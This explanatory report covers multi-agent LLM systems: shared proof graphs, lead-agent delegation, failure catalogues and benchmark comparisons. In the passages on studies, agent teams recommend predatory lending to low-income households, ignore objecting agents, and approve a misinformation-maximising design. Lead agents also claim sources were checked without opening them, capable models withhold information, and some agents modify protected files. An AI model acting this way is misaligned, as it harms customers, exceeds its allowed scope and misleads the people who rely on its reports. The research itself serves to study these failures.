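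The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026). DAPLab is the Columbia University lab behind the platform that solved the problem. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The successful run used that platform, Prove2Me. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement once it is posted (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). A proof may rely on theorems that are still open, so if theorem T follows from lemmas A and B, an agent can submit the argument from A and B to T immediately. A and B then become open problems, which other agents can work on without loading T. When both have proofs that Lean accepts, the platform marks T as proved.

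The links between statements form a graph, and the open statements at its edge are the remaining work. An agent whose context has just been compacted can query the platform for what is proved and what to try next, so it doesn't need to remember either.

Dozens of Claude agents worked from 7 to 17 August 2026, using a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, about 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. They produced about six billion tokens, roughly 200,000 per theorem and enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. People occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

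Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline of the run that shows how the agents used the graph. Minutes after the proof was complete, one agent was still relying on an earlier reading that listed the final theorem as open. It noticed a conflict and decided to query the platform directly before concluding anything. The agents could be far off when they had only their own judgement. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

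Being in the graph did not guarantee that a statement was true or worth proving. Lean would reject any proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days looking for one, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma based on an argument, and another found the error by computing a case.

The platform also checked each proof only against the statements it cited, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and it passed an independent checking tool.

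The agents no longer lost track of the project, but they still duplicated work because they worked on theorems in isolation. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

It is uncertain how much Prove2Me contributed to the success, because Anthropic published no controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues say their case studies cannot separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced a formal proof without Prove2Me, using general tools and a shared database. In both successful runs, though, the agents had a shared record outside their context windows.

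The Prove2Me record was dependable because software decided what counted as proved. A progress log in which agents tick off their own work lacks that check. A coding project's record can be nearly as dependable if the harness marks a feature as complete only when its tests pass. Software can check much less of a market study, because it can confirm that a report exists but not that its conclusions are right. Even in tasks like this, the harness can enforce some of the user's rules so that they don't depend on the agent's memory. If it blocks every payment until the laptop buyer has approved the total, the rule holds even when a summary omits it.

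## How a lead agent divides a task and merges the reports

A lead agent gives each subagent a written assignment, which is all the information the subagent has about the job, and later receives a report on work it did not see. Either the assignment or the report can leave out a fact or a rule, just as a compaction summary can.

### Claude Research, step by step

Anthropic described in June 2025 how Claude Research handles a question. The lead agent first works out a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent runs its own web searches, often several at once, and uses what it finds to refine the next query. The lead agent combines the subagents' findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't,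 it changes its strategy or creates more subagents, and the cycle repeats.

Once the lead agent stops, a separate citation agent searches the documents and the report for the passages to cite. The user then receives the report with its sources.

This arrangement suits questions that can be divided into independent parts. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among subagents and found the answer, while a single agent searching step by step did not. Overall, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, though it used far more tokens.

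The lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had misunderstood its assignment, and one slow search could hold up everything. The citation pass comes after the lead agent has decided what to claim, so a claim taken from a bad source can still get an accurate citation. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, so Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts.

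Anthropic tested that version with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, and has since replaced both models several times. Newer products also work around some of the limits. For example, OpenAI's lead agents can interrupt subagents, and Claude Code's research command takes votes on claims.

### What an assignment has to contain

According to Anthropic, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early lead agents wrote much less. When one assignment amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025, and the three left other parts of the subject uncovered.

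Lead agents also misjudged how much work a question needed. Some created 50 subagents for a simple query, and others kept searching for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic put rules into the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

For the laptop order, a good assignment might look like this:

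| Part of the assignment | Example for one subagent |
| :- | :- |
| Objective | Find the lowest total price for a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory at supplier A |
| Output format | Price before tax, sales tax, shipping, total and delivery date, each with a link and the exact line from the page |
| Tools and sources | The supplier's own website, including the checkout page, but no price-comparison sites |
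| Boundaries | Supplier A only; stop before placing an order |

An output format with a separate field for tax would have prevented the sales tax mistake, because the subagent would have had to either find the figure or leave a visible gap. A subagent asked only for "the price" can report it correctly and still mislead the lead agent.

A lead agent can also lose or change the user's rules when it delegates work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had to work together. Delegating agents frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened constraints such as price ceilings and approval requirements. The remedy for compaction should help here too. The harness can copy the user's rules word for word into every assignment, so that they don't depend on the lead agent's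 paraphrase.

Some lead agents never delegated. Lead agents could look up which other agents were available, but whether they contacted one depended mostly on whether the task description named the documents it held. Several treated incomplete files as sufficient and carried on.

Unlike the subagents in Claude Research, each of these agents acted for a separate person or organisation and had private files. The closest match to Claude Research is a set of legal tasks in which a lead agent compiled a document with help from two to four specialists who shared its goal. The researchers also relied heavily on automated labelling, and they make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often.

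### Four ways to merge

The simplest way to merge reports is to put them one after another. Nothing gets lost, but the user receives a long answer and has to spot any contradictions in it.

Summarising can remove the details that would have exposed an error. A blogger's experiment, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, gave agents different roles in an organisation that had to explain a problem. Each agent shortened the cause to fit its own role, later agents built on the shortened version, and the team settled on a misleading account. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift in this way. The experiment is limited evidence, but it shows how a series of reasonable cuts can make an account false.

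A lead agent can also reconcile the reports by finding and resolving contradictions, but only where two reports cover the same fact. An efficient division of labour avoids such overlap, so it removes the contradictions that would have revealed a mistake. The duplicate searches on semiconductors were wasteful, but they were the only part of that job on which one subagent could have contradicted another. A lead agent can keep some of this protection against mistakes, with little extra work, by assigning only the decisive facts to two subagents.

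The fourth way is to choose one report's option and discard the others, as in the laptop order. Choosing can favour errors. Suppose ten subagents each report one supplier's price, and each has a 5% chance of leaving out a charge large enough to make its offer look like the cheapest. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one report contains such an error is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The lead agent will then usually recommend the wrong supplier, even though 95% of the reports are correct on average. An error that makes a price look too high does much less harm, because it matters only if it affects the supplier that is actually cheapest.

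Even without this effect, merging gives less protection than voting, since only one subagent looks at each part. If an answer needs all ten reports to be right and each is right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right 60% of the time. The formula for repairs in a tool loop also applies to reports. If the lead agent detects four out of five wrong reports and has them corrected, the share of wrong reports falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole answer is right 90% of the time.

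### What the lead agent can check

A lead agent can detect more wrong reports if subagents quote their sources. Suppose a subagent reports "32 gigabytes, delivery on Thursday", but the supplier's page promises Thursday delivery only for the 16-gigabyte version. The report is plausible and no other subagent has visited the page, so the lead agent has no reason to doubt it, and the mistake will pass into the final answer. If the report includes the exact line from the page, the lead agent can see the mismatch without opening the page itself.

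Returning whole web pages would give the lead agent more evidence but take up too much of its context window. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their full output in files and pass the lead agent only a reference. This avoids losing information with each retelling, which Anthropic calls a "game of telephone", and works especially well for code, reports and charts. For factual research, a reasonable compromise is for subagents to return a short claim with its link and the quoted line, plus a file that the lead agent can open when two reports disagree.

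A lead agent may not check the evidence even when it has access to it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent fetching a document again to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the sites. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute gaps in verification largely to agents writing to one another in ordinary language, which means that a system can't assume a message will arrive in the format it expects.

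In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents checked each other's claims only when the surrounding software forced them to, for example by automatically comparing two results and returning a failure. A research harness could similarly open every link and confirm that the quoted line appears on the page. This would catch an invented quotation or a dead link, but not an accurately quoted price that leaves out the tax, so the output format has to require the tax separately.

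Missing reports also need a check. Lead agents routinely filed their final document before other agents had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. Some documents listed evidence as "not provided" when it was held by an agent the lead had never contacted. A harness can list the assignments and reject a final answer that doesn't account for each one. An answer that includes the note "supplier C's website did not load" is much more useful than one that compares the other two suppliers without mentioning the omission.

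The lead agent seems to matter more than any one of the specialists it directs. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores markedly, while replacing specialists raised them about as often as it lowered them. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted the criteria the final document met and so favored lead agents that wrote at length.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the catalogue of failures that many later studies use. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents, and developed the categories by analysing 150 traces by hand. Human annotators then agreed closely on how to apply the categories, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A language model labelled the remaining traces, after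 reaching a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

The table gives each kind of failure as a share of all the failures found.

| Group | Failure | Share |
| :- | :- | -: |
| System design (44.2%) | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
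| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation and loses progress | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask about an unclear instruction | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information another agent needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ends the work too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
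| | Checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

The table doesn't establish that most failures come from poor coordination rather than from the underlying models, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov read the catalogue as evidence for this. An agent working alone can repeat steps or act against its own reasoning, and those two failures make up 29% of the total. The two failures that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring input, together account for less than 3%. The traces behind the reported failure rates of 41% to 87% came from benchmark tasks, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the rates as "in production".

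A failure's share doesn't show how much damage it does either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to investigation agents running newer models. The category that best separated failed runs from successful ones was a wrong verdict when checking the result. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with Kimi K2 in 83% and 43%. This makes sense for any system that merges reports, because an earlier mistake can still be corrected until a checker approves it.

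Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the frameworks. One was ChatDev, which simulates a software company in which agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. Rewriting the agents' prompts raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the workflow so that work continued until a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers were satisfied raised it to 40.6%, but ChatDev still failed on most tasks. The other framework, AG2, improved from about 84% to 89% on mathematics problems. The study used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so current systems may fail in different proportions.

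### Errors that nobody corrects

A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what happens after agents start exchanging messages. It analyses 3,211 failed debates in which agents answered a question about medicine, finance, coding or another subject, read one another's answers and revised their own. It sorts the failures into six groups: reasoning, communication, reaching consensus, correcting errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate could contain failures from several groups.

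Failures to correct an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures in reaching consensus in 83.4%. These figures mean little without a comparison, because 91.2% of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error.

Agents kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates but only 20% of successful ones. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups, and errors in using tools or evidence were also about equally common in both.

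The researchers also tested different team designs. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing a team from three agents to seven nor putting one agent in charge brought a significant improvement.

These were debates among open models, some of them small, so the percentages don't carry over to Claude Research, but a wrong understanding could persist there too. If the lead agent misreads the user's question, it repeats the misreading in every assignment, and the subagents can return accurate reports that all answer the wrong question. Adding subagents would make the answer look better supported without correcting the misreading.

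### When the whole goal belongs to nobody

Besides facts and instructions, a team can lose the ethical judgement that its model shows when working alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that safe agents aren't necessarily safe together, even when one organisation controls them all.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams based on the same model on 12 tasks. The researchers were from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and the research programme MATS. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business problem. Its agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern, and communicated by email. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers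 wrote software. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The consultancy tasks drew on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies.

In one task, a bank wants to increase its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. Its most profitable customers include low-income households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans, refinance or pay late fees. A single agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed products to improve customers' financial health. The team of agents proposed focusing on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offering loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also recommended keeping documents that would help the bank defend the strategy to regulators.

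Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics in this task, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. A model judge assigned these scores on scales from 0 to 1, using a rubric based on the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. "Ethics" here therefore means keeping to those principles.

Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a single agent that refuses gets a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. But when the researchers left out all refusals in the consultancy tasks, about 78% of the gap remained. The gap also appeared with human judges, who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin and gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38.

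The researchers' explanation is that no agent had the whole goal. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those preparing financial projections or searching the web just did their part. Some ignored emails from agents that objected, then stopped writing to them. The agent compiling the proposal therefore received and merged contributions mostly from agents willing to take part.

Something similar happened in the software tasks. In one, agents had to build a system that recommends news articles, and the most-viewed articles were more likely to be false. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in all capitals, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50. Review by another agent didn't reliably help. In one run, an agent asked for approval of a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer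 approved it even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

This explanation comes from reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the gap itself. To test it directly, researchers could write the ethical constraint into every assignment and measure how much of the gap disappeared. The choice of model also matters, since the gap became much smaller when the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents.

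| Tasks | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Ten consultancy tasks | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Treatment policy for sepsis patients | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Dividing the work therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's ethical judgement. In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, Opus 4.5 kept almost all of its ethical judgement when working in a team. In the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the gap between working alone and working in a team stayed the same. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the improvement without learning that the gap remained.

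## When several agents do better than one, and when they do worse

A team of agents usually costs more than a single agent. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on what the single agent could have done with the same budget, which many published comparisons leave out.

### Teamwork or extra computation?

Claude Research's 90.2% lead over a single agent may come partly from using more tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams of agents used about 15 times as many. Claude Research therefore probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

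Anthropic also analyzed why scores differed on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

A team can still be useful if its only advantage is a larger token budget. Each subagent has its own context window, so a team can use more tokens than would fit in a single agent's. A team can also save time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A better model can help more than a larger budget, though. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

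On shorter tasks, a team's advantage can disappear when a single agent gets the same amount of computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team of agents working in sequence on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. With the same total number of model calls, the team completed about two more of the 134 tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times the single agent's computation, both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

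### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five arrangements.

| Arrangement | How the agents worked |
| :- | :- |
| Single agent | One agent did the whole task |
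| Independent agents | Three agents worked separately, and the harness joined their outputs without comparing them |
| Lead agent | A lead agent directed three subagents for up to five rounds |
| Discussion | Three agents exchanged and revised their answers over three rounds |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directed subagents that could also message one another |

The researchers tested all nine models on four of the six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one model before they ran the other two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows the single agents' average success rate on each benchmark and how much two of the team arrangements changed it.

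| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
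| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise in the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5 percentage points, so the average is a very poor guide to the result on any particular task.

The traces suggest why financial analysis and planning came out so differently. For a question about a company, one subagent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while a single agent had to do all this in turn and covered less. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting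 needed its own agent, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Most of the gain on financial analysis didn't require coordination. Three independent agents, which looked for information without seeing one another's work, achieved a gain of 57%, about 70% of the gain achieved when a fourth agent directed them.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same computational budget, but other figures in the paper suggest the teams had more. The appendix lists a maximum of 10 iterations for a single agent, while a team with a lead agent could use up to 45 (three subagents, each with three iterations in each of five rounds). On average, the single agents took 7.2 turns and these teams took 27.7. The teams also achieved about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, even though their overall success rate was almost the same. If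 the teams did have more computation, their average gain of zero is a worse result than it appears, and some of their improvement on financial analysis may have come from the larger budget.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A plausible reason is that a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while coordinating the team takes just as much work.

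The threshold comes from an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Leaving out a small term for overlapping work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when b = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that more agents make the result worse.

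The table only partly supports this. With a lead agent, performance fell on all three benchmarks where the single-agent score was above the threshold, but below it, the change ranged from −19.2% to +80.8%. So a low single-agent score leaves room for improvement but doesn't make it likely. Discussion among agents also improved results on Workbench by 5.6%, even though single agents already succeeded on 62.9% of its tasks.

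The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is uncertain too, since its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 after correcting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor after the correction. But that mainly reflects the fact that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team, and it does not show that adding agents helps less on easy tasks.

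Chance may also explain part of the pattern. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. If a single agent happens to do well on those 20, its score rises and the team's apparent advantage shrinks, even if the team does no worse. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on these two benchmarks, but there were only 16 cases, of which it got 15 right.

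Kim and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. In that version, they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which is closer to what the data support.

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations the researchers left out when fitting it. An equation with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing to the predictions.

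The equation is better at ranking arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, but these came from the same benchmarks as the rest. On the web research benchmark, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best for each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%, which fits the idea that weaker single agents have more to gain.

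### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent amplify them 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks.

The two factors measure the extra work that arises during a run when agents fail to coordinate, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the traces. The paper reports that teams' rate of task failure is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of all tasks, 1.18 times the single agents' rate, and teams with a lead agent failed on 53.7%.

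A higher factor in the traces also did not significantly predict a lower success rate (p = 0.658). It had a small effect only in combination with the single agent's score. In this study, adding a lead agent to a group of independent agents reduced the failure rate by about 15%, which is less than the fourfold improvement in reliability that comparing 17.2 with 4.4 might suggest.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

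A comparison in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how much a team's advantage can depend on where its agents may look. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could coordinate with the others on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to search particular parts of the code without contact with one another.

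| Using Claude Mythos Preview | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, and three times as many per token. But the independent agents had been told to search only the core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the coordinating agents found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found a similar number per token. The coordinating agents' clearest advantage was that they could choose where to search, which independent agents could also have been allowed to do.

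Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A developer trying to find as many bugs as possible has reason to use both methods. The choice of model also made a large difference. A team based on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic expects coordination to become more valuable for bug hunting. Agents in the team built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Bug hunting is an easy case for a team, because an agent that misses a bug doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

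### A strong lead agent with cheaper subagents

Writing a program is harder to divide, and some stages of the work benefit more from extra agents than others. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, compared the stages using three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family: Sol, the strongest, then Terra, and Luna, which is much cheaper than Sol. Their main test was ProgramBench, where agents can run the program they have to rebuild but not see its code. They measured how much each extra dollar improved the result:

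efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

Teams of only Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, even though the agents worked in parallel. The fastest teams had a lead agent that kept working while its subagents ran. With little guidance, this arrangement lowered scores by about 6 points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its subagents did. Telling the lead to collect every report first eliminated the drop.

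On ProgramBench, delegating only the planning to subagents gave the same score as delegating the planning, coding and testing, at half the cost. Each additional $100 raised the score by 3.8 points when subagents only planned and by 1.4 points when they worked on every stage. Planning in ProgramBench means running the hidden program to find out how it behaves, and several agents can investigate different features at once. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the file layout and tests in advance, subagents helped most with the coding.

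Cheaper models also worked well as planners. A Sol lead agent with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the added cost. With 16 Luna planners, it came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, although this result comes from a single run.

When Luna agents wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol working alone and still cost more. A strong lead agent can use what cheaper planners learn about a program, but it has to integrate any code they write. Adding coding agents stopped helping after the fourth, even when they rarely edited the same files, because the lead had more pieces of the program to put together.

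Cheap subagents did not make up for a weaker lead agent. A Terra lead agent with Luna subagents scored 10.3% lower than a single Sol agent. Letting agents message one another while they worked didn't help Sol or Terra teams, and it lowered Luna teams' scores by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most of the messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the results anyway.

Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams on web research. Teams whose lead agent and subagents used different models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Giving the stronger model to the subagents worked slightly better than giving it to the lead, perhaps because the lead has nothing to work from if a subagent overlooks the right page. The best place for an expensive model therefore seems to depend on which agent has the hardest job.

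Samway and colleagues chose not to equalise budgets. Their results show that paying for a team can produce a better program, but a single Sol agent might have improved as much if the same money had paid for longer reasoning or several attempts.

Smaller models can also do better on long programming tasks when they work in teams. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that assigns responsibilities and reviews shared work raised the pass rate on LongCLI-Bench by 10 points for MiniMax-M3, 12.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The MiniMax agents completed many more of the requested changes but also modified protected files more often, which slightly increased the number of existing features they broke.

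### Models trained to work in teams

In June 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, because few parts of it could be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Since then, teams of Claude agents have written a 100,000-line compiler and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects show that a team can complete work of this size, but neither included a comparison with a single agent given the same budget.

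Training may explain part of the change. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

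Training for teamwork matters because more capable models don't automatically cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports experiments in which groups using OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible joint result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reported a similar problem in coding, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

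On web research, teams of agents now outperform single agents that already score far above Kim and colleagues' threshold. The BrowseComp scores in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and, for two later models, from R&D World (2026), which compiled them from another Anthropic system card.

| Model | Single agent | Several agents | Reduction in wrong answers |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
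| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The newer the model, the more a team helped, but the scores don't show how much computation each arrangement used. The gains could therefore come from better teamwork, more computation or both.

Beyond a certain team size, adding agents seems to improve speed more than answer quality. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the largest gain between one agent and ten. A team of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up given more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit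 and attributed the result mainly to the strength of the model.

Ord has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish, using a formula from the economics of human teams. In this formula, n agents finish a task about n^λ times as fast as one agent. When λ is 1, doubling the team halves the time. For teams using GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten agents would then be about 3 to 5 times as fast as one and use 2 to 3 times as much computation in total. A hundred would be 10 to 25 times as fast and use 4 to 10 times as much.

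This formula assumes that a single agent would eventually finish the task. A paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, described in Understanding AI, suggests that this isn't always true. Teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

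## Agents changing the same files and systems at the same time

Agents that write software together often edit the same files, run their tests on the same machines and wait in the same queues, so one agent can undo another's work while doing its own job correctly. A research subagent, by contrast, can write a bad report without damaging another subagent's report.

### How a correct edit disappears

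Suppose two agents are improving an online shop, and both need to change the file that calculates the total price. Each reads version 1. The first agent adds sales tax and saves the file. The second agent, still working from version 1, then adds shipping and saves its copy over the first agent's. The file now includes shipping but not tax, a problem programmers call a lost update. No error message appears, and each agent truthfully reports that its change worked.

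Edits to different files can also clash. For example, one agent might change the price function to return cents instead of dollars while another writes an invoice page that expects dollars. Each edit works when its agent tests it alone, but the combined code produces bills that are a hundred times too high.

The risk grows with the size of the team. If the changes of any two agents clash with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that a given agent's change clashes with nobody else's in a team of n is

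no clash = (1 − q)^(n − 1)

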